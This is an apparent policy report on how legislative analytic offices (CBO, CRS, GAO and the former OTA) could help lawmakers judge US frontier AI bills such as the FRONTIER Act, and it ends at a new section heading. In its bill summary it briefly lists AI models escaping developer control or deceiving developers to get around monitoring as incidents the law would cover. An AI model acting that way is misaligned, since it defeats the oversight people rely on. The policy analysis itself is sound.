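# Nonpartisan analytic offices and AI legislation: what legislators use, and whether compute and cost estimates could work like a budget score

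## What legislative analytic offices do and what AI bills ask of them

A support agency is a nonpartisan body that works for a legislature rather than the executive branch. Its staff estimate what bills would cost, audit government programmes, study new technologies and answer members' questions. Legislatures keep such staff because members vote on many more subjects than they can study, and because most of the people who could advise them have a stake in the outcome. A department that wants a programme, for example, will also supply the figures for it unless somebody else can. Congress largely relied on the executive branch for federal budget figures until 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office during a dispute with President Nixon over money he had declined to spend.

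Congress and several states are writing laws for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These laws depend on quantities that few legislators have worked with before, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or the probability that the model helps someone build a weapon.

### The offices

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has the narrowest job of Congress's support agencies and the strongest legal footing. Its founding statute requires a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, other than appropriation bills. A cost estimate, or score, is an official projection of how a bill would change government spending and revenue compared with a baseline, which is CBO's projection under current law. A 1995 statute also requires CBO to judge whether the cost of a bill's private-sector mandates, meaning duties on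 companies or individuals, passes a statutory threshold. CBO publishes its estimates and makes no recommendations. Committee leaders can also ask for an early, informal figure, which can stay private for as long as the draft does.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, takes questions from any member or committee. It writes background reports, which have been public by law since 2018. It also writes memoranda for the office that asked, which stay confidential unless the member releases them. No rule requires anyone to consult CRS before a vote.

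The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor. Statutes require some of its reports, committee leaders request much of the rest of its work, and its head, the Comptroller General, initiates a little. Requests from members without a senior committee post get lower priority. GAO publishes most of what it writes, except classified or sensitive material, and unlike CBO it makes recommendations. Its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) does part of the work once done by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress defunded in 1995.

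California's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), founded in 1941, is older than CBO. It publishes a review of the governor's budget each year. State law also requires it to analyse the fiscal effects of statewide ballot measures, and the state prints that analysis in the voter guide. Appropriations committee staff write the fiscal analysis for ordinary bills, so the LAO had no duty to estimate the cost of the frontier AI law that California enacted in 2025. The German Bundestag and the British Parliament also have science and technology offices, but neither office scores bills.

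### Four kinds of product

"Nonpartisan analysis" covers several products, and a legislator who needs one gets little help from another. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would put safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models, can illustrate each.

A cost estimate of that bill would show what the government would spend on a new regulator in the Commerce Department and what it would collect in registration fees and penalties. CBO would also compare the developers' own costs, mostly for audits and reports, with the mandate threshold. A score would not measure whether the audits make a disaster less likely.

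A technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects and sets out policy options and their trade-offs without choosing among them. In 2025 GAO published one on generative AI's effects on people and the environment. An assessment for the FRONTIER Act might compare ways of deciding which models the law should cover (by computing power, money spent, or tested ability) and identify which dangerous models each rule would miss.

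A confidential answer is quicker to produce and narrower in scope. A member from Illinois, whose state requires outside audits of frontier developers, might ask CRS whether the federal bill would void that requirement. A CRS lawyer would reply in a memorandum that perhaps nobody outside the member's office would ever read. This confidentiality is one reason outsiders have trouble measuring how much CRS affects legislation.

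An audit looks at how a programme works once it exists. Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act would have the Comptroller General report every year on the private organisations that the government licenses to check AI developers: how many there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out, and how independent they are of the AI industry. (The bill also uses the word "audit" for something different, a check on a developer by an outside party that the developer pays.)

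### The federal bills

The current federal effort began as a single 269-page discussion draft, which is text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had four titles, and only the first dealt with frontier AI. The other three covered subjects ranging from AI literacy in schools to liquid cooling for data centres.

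The frontier title would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs). A cutoff like this, above which a law imposes duties, is called a compute threshold. According to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk. All frontier developers would have had to report serious incidents to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The director would also have licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit the large developers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that these audits would have taken place twice a year and that the maximum penalty would have been $1 million a day.

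A package this broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into separate bills. Those assigned to the House Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The article gives eleven as both the number of bills that cleared that committee and the total number in the package, so the exact count is unclear. At the time, Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

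The frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Duties that start here |
|---|---|---|
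| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months, counting affiliates | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use of models |
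| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the same period | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, while the licensed verifier judges whether the plan, and how the company carries it out, is good enough. The verifier's check matters because a company with a weak plan could pass the audit every year, but only the very largest companies would face that check.

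The plans and reports concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model materially contributes, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident can involve much less harm. Examples include theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work), loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

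Rulemaking would pass from the CAISI director to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model or its use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

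By December 2026 it was unclear whether the bill's authors, Trahan and Obernolte, still agreed on it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The changes include wider incident reporting and new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan published a summary of the new version on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later. Unpassed bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January, so analysts preparing for 2027 would be working on a bill whose text is not yet public.

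### State laws and preemption

Several states have moved faster. The fullest comparison of their measures is *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026 and comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026, and by July Trahan's office listed it among the state statutes. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at earlier stages when CSIS compared them. All of these measures require the developer to write a safety plan, publish at least a redacted version, assess its models for dangerous abilities and take steps against the risks it finds.

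The Illinois, California and New York laws differ on third-party audits. Illinois requires them. California and New York only require a developer to disclose whether it used one, and legislators in both states put an audit requirement in the bill and then removed it. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Utah's HB 286 used the same 10²⁶ threshold as the federal drafts and passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

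Whether these laws survive depends on preemption, the power of a federal statute to displace state law. Three versions have come before Congress in six months. The June draft would have barred state laws on AI model development for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed it, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI. The narrower July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' July summary gives no time limit, although critics still attribute the three-year term to the bill.

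Trahan's November version would make the federal law a floor. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), state laws more protective than the federal one would stand, and the federal law would override weaker ones. This rule would be hard to apply to a state law that required incident reports sooner than the federal law does but left audits optional. A court or an agency would have to decide whether "more protective" describes the whole statute or each clause.

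### What an analyst would have to work out

Coverage comes first because everything else depends on how many companies the law reaches, and small changes in wording move companies in and out. Under the June draft, a company that trains frontier models was a "frontier developer" if its revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $50 million, and a large one if it exceeded $500 million. The July bill dropped the revenue test for the lowest tier and added spending to the tests for the upper ones. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year, has spent $2 billion on AI over three years and trains a model above 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the June draft but count as a large developer under the July bill. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and only $400 million of AI spending over the three years would move from the large tier to the lowest. Nobody can estimate the cost of either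 version without a list of actual companies and decent figures for each. The units also cause confusion, as when an otherwise careful CSIS comparison defines FLOPs as operations per second, which is a speed, although the thresholds in these bills count total operations.

Compliance costs are harder to estimate. The largest developers would have to pay an outside auditor and a licensed verifier, and there is no market yet to set verifiers' prices. Interested parties have produced their own estimates. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he attributes to faster AI adoption,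 and that the calculation rests on the association's own assumptions. Most of the estimated saving therefore depends on a forecast of how much state laws slow adoption. The forecast may be reasonable, but a member who doubts it needs someone without a stake to check it.

Another question is how much risk the law would remove. The FRONTIER Act makes this a legal test, under which a developer has done enough when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The text contains no method for estimating either probability. Organisations applying for a verifier's licence would propose their own benchmarks, and the Under Secretary would decide whether these were adequate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the same trade association, argued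 at a panel on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. His members have an interest in delay, but his point is still valid.

Finally, any such law can become outdated quickly. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, allowing for gains in algorithmic efficiency. But if those gains let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computation, the threshold would need to fall, and only Congress could lower it. The timetable is also slow. Even if the regulator met its 180-day deadline for the licensing rules and licensed a verifier that same day, the largest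 developers would have another year to retain one, so the first outside judgement of a safety plan might come about eighteen months after enactment.

People who agree that legislators need help with these questions disagree about where it should come from. Some want Congress to reestablish a dedicated technology office, with its own scientists and enough time to study a subject before a bill on it arrives. Others would spend the money on GAO, CRS and CBO, which already have staff, legal powers and working relations with both parties. A more ambitious proposal would require an estimate for every AI bill, with computing power and development cost as common units, as dollars are in a budget score. Still others would leave most of the technical work to outside experts at CAISI, universities and AI companies, because they think a legislature can never pay enough to keep them on staff.

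## The case for a dedicated technology office

In the 1960s, the congressional committees that oversaw federal research got their technical advice largely from the executive agencies that would spend the money. Representatives Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, and Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, spent years arguing that Congress needed its own advisers, and in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment. Kate Kohn, who recounts this history in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), thinks AI companies have put Congress back in the position it was in before 1972. Their lobbyists are offering draft bills to members, who have little technical help in judging what a clause would do.

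The companies also employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* gives lobbying figures for Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that add up to about $48.5 million in a year, though not all of it was spent on AI. In the same article, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but earns its money from selling chips, so it has a financial interest in the advice it gives on rules for chip sales. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute and the policy analyst Zach Graves argued in 2018 for rebuilding OTA. Kosar wants a broker who can "help legislators understand what they're not being told."

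Grant Tudor writes in The New Republic that Congress already has more advice than it can use. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety rules and standards led by industry, Anthropic wants independent evaluators inside the companies and slower development, and Nvidia denies that safety requires slowing down. Before members choose among these positions, they need to know which of the underlying factual claims are true, which are still unsettled, and what each proposal would probably do. Tudor thinks Congress lacks the staff to work that out, and that an office serving only Congress could do it.

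Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House when Congress closed OTA, thought members could ask scientists directly. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that members already do, but that even a conversation with a Nobel laureate often leaves them with one person's word against another's. He once told a congressman that he needed "a house inspector", an independent person who checks the quality of the available information and fits it to the decision at hand.

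Congress already has support agencies, but advocates say their other duties limit their work on technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* contrasts the proposed office with GAO, which mainly evaluates existing programmes, and CRS, which has to answer quickly on every subject before Congress. Kosar calls GAO's technology team "better than nothing." Blair says that CRS works from published material. That approach suits preemption law, where the statutes and cases are public, better than frontier AI, where much of what matters is recent, disputed or known only inside companies, and somebody has to bring the experts together to establish it.

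The members who want the office back make the argument more personally. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, trusts his own judgement on energy technology but not on cybersecurity or gene drives, according to *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from Rep. Don Beyer's office. Mark Takano, the California Democrat who leads the effort, says "Congress cannot continue flying blind into the future." Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, wants evidence that would let Congress deal with hard problems "without unnecessarily hindering innovation." His reason matters politically because a reliable account of which dangers are real is as useful to members who distrust regulation as to those who favour it.

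### How OTA made a report

A study usually began when the chair of a congressional committee requested one from the Technology Assessment Board, made up of six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties. Board members at first had their own aides working inside OTA. As Erica Goldman recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), the board later stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing outside advisers. Members of Congress still decided which subjects the office studied.

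Once the board approved a study, OTA staff ran it and hired contractors for parts of the research. The original plan was for contractors to do nearly everything, with a small staff coordinating them. But Blair recalls that the contractors' reports were too technical and abstract for committee aides to use, so OTA's permanent staff wrote the reports themselves, drawing on the contractors' work and adding the policy context.

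OTA's outside advisory panels included experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. For a study of frontier AI audits, such a panel might include a safety researcher from an AI laboratory, an auditor, a state official and a critic who thinks audits are worthless. The staff would hear the best objections to their analysis while they could still change it. OTA also relied on peer review, which Blair counts among the features that made its reports strong.

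The finished report offered options without a recommendation. OTA had made recommendations in its first assessment, and Blair thinks the office realised this was a mistake. He accepts that some readers may have inferred a preference from how later reports described the options, but says the staff did not intend to convey one.

The requesting committee received the full report, and every member could get a summary. Committee aides read the reports more than members did, and OTA put much effort into one-page versions that a senator might read in full. Its analysts also stayed available afterwards. In the late 1980s, while Congress debated the Clean Air Act, OTA followed an assessment with modelling for both sides of the committees, for example on whether a provision would affect a particular state. OTA also drew shorter background papers and memoranda from its larger studies.

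OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years, roughly 33 a year, with a core staff that Blair puts at 140-odd. A full study could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When the office closed, it cost $22 million a year, about one per cent of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies. In a 1990 survey, none of the congressional staff called the office "not useful."

### What a report could do for a decision

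In 1993 OTA published *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction: Assessing the Risks*. Tudor describes it as a plain-language report that covered the effects of different weapons, the technical side of monitoring and controlling their production, and the trade-offs among policies that might stop their spread. It included an estimate that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington could, in the right weather, kill up to three million people, a toll that could exceed that of a nuclear bomb, weight for weight.

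Eight years later, someone mailed anthrax spores to newsrooms and to the office of Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader. Five people died and 17 more were infected. Members of Congress urgently wanted to know how easily an attacker could get such a weapon and what a larger attack would do. They cited the 1993 report at a hearing that November, six years after Congress had stopped funding the office that wrote it.

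The anthrax figure is an estimate of the deaths that would follow if an attacker already had 100 kilograms of anthrax, could spread it effectively and had favorable weather. It doesn't include the chance of anyone managing all that, which is much harder to estimate. A similar study for the FRONTIER Act could describe how much a model adds to the abilities of someone trying to make a pathogen, which signs of misuse a developer could detect, and what different safeguards would cost. The bill's legal test also depends on the probability of catastrophe. An assessment could narrow the disagreement about that probability but would probably not end it.

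Two of Tudor's other examples are more closely tied to a vote. In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers put chemical markers, called taggants, into explosives so police could trace a bomb from its debris. Manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and would not work. OTA concluded that they could help investigators, but also found real concerns about their safety and the cost of tracing. Congress left the requirement out. Tudor argues that the study made a difference even though the manufacturers got what they wanted, because members no longer had to take the industry's word for it. That seems right, and a member weighing an AI laboratory's complaint about audit costs would need the same help today.

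The second example, on polygraphs, had a clearer effect. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved to expand their use in investigating leaks of classified information, and Congress asked OTA whether they could detect lying. OTA found that polygraphs could register signs of stress but could not reliably distinguish stress caused by deception from stress caused by other anxiety. Congress temporarily halted the expansion while it considered the evidence, and drew on OTA's findings again a few years later when it restricted polygraph tests by private employers. OTA could make the question testable by separating what the machine measures from what its users infer. Many claims about AI evaluations can be separated in the same way. A test may reliably record that a model refused a dangerous request, while people still disagree about whether it would refuse outside the test.

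These cases are good evidence that the method could work on contested technical questions. But Tudor is an advocate and picked them from several hundred reports, so they don't reliably show how often it did.

### The attempts to bring it back

Takano introduced his first bill to revive and rename the office in September 2019. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democrats and one Republican as sponsors, and the bill died in committee. An attempt to fund the office had come closer to succeeding that spring, when the House Appropriations Committee advanced $6 million to reopen OTA, according to Behrens's *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (2019). The final spending law left the office closed, and Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributes that largely to a review that Congress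 had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration. In judging whether reopening OTA was viable, the reviewers considered Congress's long failure to agree on it. Rep. Sean Casten objected to their judging the politics at all. In an article his office posted (Rep. Sean Casten's office, 2019), he said that closing OTA "didn't save the government a dime" and had made Congress more dependent on lobbyists.

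Takano tried again in 2022. LegiScan lists 32 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans for that bill, which died in the same committee. In 2023 he introduced another, and Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, sponsored a Senate version, but neither bill advanced.

The current bill, H.R. 10946, dates from 29 October 2026. Takano's co-sponsors are Obernolte, Casten, Don Beyer of Virginia and Bill Foster of Illinois. It would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and amend the 1972 statute, which is still in force, so Congress would not have to create a new agency. The fullest account of its provisions comes from the trade outlet MeriTalk. Comparing them with those of the earlier bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), shows what the sponsors have added.

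| | OTA before 1995 | 2023 House bill | H.R. 10946 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick help | Follow-up work, mostly for committees | For any member, without board review; no deadline | For any member or committee, without board approval; reply within 14 calendar days |
| Full assessments | Mostly at the request of committee chairs | Any member or committee may ask; board reviews the request | Board sets priorities and approves major studies |
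| Balance between parties | Evenly split board | Equal numbers of studies for each party's requests, as far as practicable | Same aim, plus a public yearly count of requests and completed work by party |
| Looking ahead | A priorities list, which the board resisted | A general instruction to be forward-looking | A duty to scan for emerging trends and report them to Congress |
| Temporary experts | Rotating staff alongside the core staff | Allowed, with no fixed term | Terms of up to one year, with measures against conflicts of interest |

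The 2026 bill would also make completed assessments public, as the 2023 bill would have. It would require the office to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating work.

The temporary appointments matter more for AI than for most subjects. A legislature can't match a frontier laboratory's pay, but it might borrow one of the laboratory's engineers for a year. That engineer would know how the companies count training computation, and would probably expect to go back to one of them. Conflict rules could keep her off a study of her own employer, but they could hardly stop her from sharing the industry's assumptions. Critics already make that complaint about privately funded technology fellowships in Congress. A large assessment may also take more than a year, leaving the permanent staff to finish it without her.

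The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) makes a rival proposal in its *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026). The bill would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor as a central, nonpartisan hub for technical resources across Congress. In July the commission was still looking for members to introduce it in either chamber.

### Slow reports, and too few readers

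The most common complaint about OTA was that it took too long. LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?* notes that the office's main reports were large and often took years, and argues that the format would suit today's pace of technology even less. Blair agrees that finishing studies in time was one of the office's main difficulties. A two-year study of the June 2026 frontier AI draft would arrive in mid-2028, but a new bill replaced that draft within two months.

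The fourteen-day deadline is the bill's main answer, but its value depends on what the office already knows. A member might ask whether a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will still cover the most dangerous models in two years. If the office has studied compute thresholds, an analyst can adapt that work and reply within the deadline. Otherwise, the analyst can only summarise what other people have published, which CRS can already do. The 2023 bill explicitly limited quick help to what "existing research and staff expertise" could support. Full assessments therefore still have to come first, and the reported provisions of H.R. 10946 set no deadline for them.

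These studies don't have to take years. Germany's parliamentary office published one on generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. A study can also outlast the bill that prompted it if it addresses a lasting question, such as how to define a frontier model, rather than the wording of a particular draft.

Starting early also helps, which is the purpose of the scanning duty. OTA's best example is its 1980s study of the electricity industry. OTA began the study partly because it expected a debate over deregulation, at a time when many utilities were warning that competition would make the system collapse. The study found that a more competitive system was technically workable if Congress proceeded carefully. Blair remembers that John Dingell, who was caught between the two sides, was especially grateful.

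But an earlier attempt to make foresight routine went badly. Russell Peterson, OTA's second director, drew up a list of priorities for future study, and the committee chairs on the board objected because it would take staff away from work they wanted done immediately. The bill would give foresight a basis in law, but a small staff would still have to take time away from members' current questions to study what Congress may need in 2029.

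The other longstanding objection is that OTA mainly served committee chairs. Blair agrees, and thinks this left the office with too few defenders when one election replaced a third of Congress and the new members did not know what OTA was. Goldman goes further, arguing that OTA closed because too few members ever used it. She draws on work by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice shapes decisions when people trust the science (credibility), regard the process as fair (legitimacy), and find the result relevant to their decisions (salience). She thinks OTA achieved credibility and legitimacy but never salience.

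H.R. 10946 addresses this objection more directly than it addresses slowness. A first-term member with no committee post could write to the office and get an answer in two weeks, without needing approval from a chair or board. The yearly counts would show whether one party was getting more from the office than the other, and would give its director a reason to seek requests from the party that was asking less.

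But Cash, Clark and colleagues also found that most efforts to improve one of the three qualities weaken the others. OTA earned its reputation through a balanced board, a panel of people who disagreed, and outside review. An answer written in two weeks could go through little of that process. If an analyst tells a Democrat that a proposed audit would catch a certain kind of failure, and a Republican later finds the answer misleading, the office can't point to a panel that examined it. The office could limit quick answers to conclusions that a full assessment has already tested, and clearly mark anything that goes further.

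Balancing assessments by party could also work badly. If Democrats requested thirty full studies and Republicans six, strict equality would limit the office to twelve, even if it had the staff for twenty. The words "to the greatest extent practicable" would allow the office to do more, but the director would then have to publish the imbalance and defend it.

### What the office would cost

The bill specifies no funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* gives the most recent request as $6 million, in the 2019 attempt. OTA's final budget of $22 million would be about $45 million in today's money. Graves thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year. He also expects it would have to work differently from OTA, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s.

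These figures would fund very different offices. OTA's final cost per member of core staff, including contractors and all other expenses, was about $320,000 in today's money. At that rate, $6 million would support about 19 people. If each of the 535 voting members of Congress sent in one question a year, each of those 19 people would have to answer 28, compared with about four each for OTA's old staff of 140. They would also have to write the assessments on which good quick answers depend. A budget of $6 million could make sense for a first year, when the office would still be hiring. As a permanent budget, it would leave the promise of help for every member largely unmet, or else the fourteen-day replies would crowd out the long studies that distinguish the office from CRS.

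Because the 1972 statute never lapsed, Congress could reopen OTA with an appropriation alone, as Blair points out, and the office would come back under its old rules. H.R. 10946 would rename the office and improve its rules, but without an appropriation the office would still have no staff. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Kosar considers the sums involved negligible in federal spending, but notes that few members are willing to ask for more staff because voters tend to think Congress already has too many.

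## The case for strengthening existing offices

GAO and CRS already do much of what H.R. 10946 would ask of a new office, with fewer staff than they once had. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman 2020), a paper for Harvard's Ash Center, reports that GAO lost 35 per cent of its staff between 1994 and 2015 and CRS lost 27 per cent. Some people would therefore rebuild these offices, and tell them more clearly what Congress wants to know about AI, before creating another agency. A new agency would compete with them for money because the same annual spending bill funds all of them.

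A new office would also need defenders. In 1995 Speaker Gingrich wanted to close a congressional agency as an example before cutting the executive branch, and OTA was the smallest. A technology team inside GAO is harder to single out, though it would share any cut to GAO's budget. The National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress's Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake* criticises a House proposal to give GAO about half its previous budget for 2026.

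GAO's staff have long experience of getting information from federal agencies, and the legal authority to ask for it. For a 2025 review of generative AI in government, GAO analysed the problems that 12 agencies had reported and interviewed White House officials about their policies. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Commerce Department would hold developers' registrations and incident reports, and GAO could examine how well the department used them, though this wouldn't give GAO access to the developers' own files.

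A new office would need years to match GAO's reputation. GAO's acting head, Williams Brown (2026), told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that the agency testified 46 times in fiscal year 2025, and that members and witnesses cited its work in more than 185 other hearings. She also credited that work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits, in a year when Congress gave GAO $812 million. GAO calculated the benefits itself, from cases where Congress or an agency acted on one of its recommendations. Its technology assessments offer options instead of recommendations, so the $62.7 billion is weak evidence that the assessments are worth the money.

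### How STAA grew and what it does

GAO started assessing technologies in 2002, when Congress gave it $500,000 for a pilot. The first study, on biometrics for border security, came out that November, and for years afterwards GAO produced only a few a year. Senate appropriators pushed for a larger program in 2018. GAO launched STAA in January 2019 with 49 staff, and planned to have 70 by that autumn and perhaps 140 later.

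As of March 2025, GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected that STAA would have 175 staff that year. The team's degrees included 42 PhDs and covered fields such as microbiology and aerospace engineering. That would make STAA bigger than OTA was, but STAA also audits federal science programmes, and Graves and Schuman wrote in 2020 that slightly less than half of its resources went to technology assessments. STAA issued six assessments in 2024, far fewer than the number of reports OTA published in a typical year, though OTA's reports varied in length.

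Many members encounter STAA through its informal advice. In 2024 the team gave more than 90 technical consultations, some within a day, to over a dozen committees and more than 20 members or their staff. During 2023 and 2024 GAO's experts commented on 17 draft bills, which GAO counts as AI legislation, although the topics it lists include infectious disease preparedness. In one case its experts advised committee staff for six months on several important AI bills before markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. They sometimes replied within 24 hours, whereas H.R. 10946 would require a new office to reply within fourteen days.

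STAA writes two-page "Spotlights", which typically take three months to produce. It had published 53 by early 2025, on subjects such as deepfakes and generative AI in health care. Between 2019 and early 2025, the team also issued 67 audits with 210 recommendations, and agencies had carried out 94 of them.

Members have less equal access to the longer products. Graves and Schuman found that in practice GAO did not usually consider requests from individual members, who come last in its order of priority. GAO has tried to improve access by assigning senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who hold no senior committee post. It also reported in 2025 that it had responded to every congressional request on science and technology, but a response can be a briefing. A first-term member who wants a full study of compute thresholds would still do better to ask a committee chair to request it.

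### One assessment, from request to publication

In 2023 Democratic Senators Ed Markey and Gary Peters asked GAO to assess the harms of generative AI, including environmental harms. The project began that November, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology offices. GAO published its assessment in April 2025, about 17 months later. Graves and Schuman put OTA's average at 18 months, so at least in this case STAA was hardly faster than OTA, which critics remember as too slow.

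GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how generative AI affects the environment and people, and what policymakers could do about those effects. Most of the environmental estimates available to GAO covered the energy used to train a model and the resulting carbon emissions, and few covered water. US data centres used about 4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2022, but GAO could not say how much of that went to generative AI, because companies generally do not report it.

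GAO's findings about effects on people were even more tentative. It described five risks, including unsafe systems that give false information or help someone do harm. It said definitive statements were difficult because the technology changes quickly and private developers do not disclose some key technical information.

GAO then set out policy options, with ways to carry out each one and considerations for and against it. Both halves of the report included the option of keeping current policy. For environmental effects, the other options were to improve data collection and to encourage more efficient models and hardware. Developers could report each model's energy and water use, for instance, but they might regard the figures as proprietary, and it could be hard to separate generative AI's use from the rest of a data centre's. For effects on people, GAO suggested encouraging developers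 to use existing risk management frameworks, or having industry share best practices and set standards. It warned that independent outside review under such frameworks "may be insufficient, costly, and time-consuming."

That warning applies to the FRONTIER Act's audits, but a member could do little with it. GAO did not estimate the cost of outside review or compare different forms of it. Its example steps were also voluntary, with government encouraging developers to act and developers free to choose. Someone drafting a bill needs to know what happens when developers are required to act.

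Markey cited GAO's report within a week while urging colleagues to pass his own bill, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to measure AI's environmental effects (Office of Senator Markey, *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts*, 2025). He had first introduced the bill in February 2024, three months into GAO's study, so the report gave him independent support for a measure he had already written. That is useful to a sponsor, but much less than OTA's admirers claim for the polygraph study.

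STAA's next AI assessment is closer in subject to the frontier bills. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* lists the project, which began in May 2026 and covers how AI has changed what attackers can do, how defenders use it, what difficulties they face, and which policies might help. The FRONTIER Act counts some AI-assisted cyberattacks as catastrophic risks, so the findings on attackers could inform that part of the bill.

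This project is unusual for STAA. Williams Brown's list of GAO technology assessments since 2019, finished and under way, has 44 entries. Eight have artificial intelligence in the title, and four of those concern particular uses such as drug development or medical diagnostics. None of the titles mentions compute thresholds, outside audits of developers or catastrophic risk. Congress may be the reason, because requests and legal mandates take up at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources. This strengthens the argument for directing existing offices better, since a committee chair could request a study of compute thresholds by letter. STAA could also begin such a study without a request, as it starts some assessments on its own initiative.

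### What CRS adds

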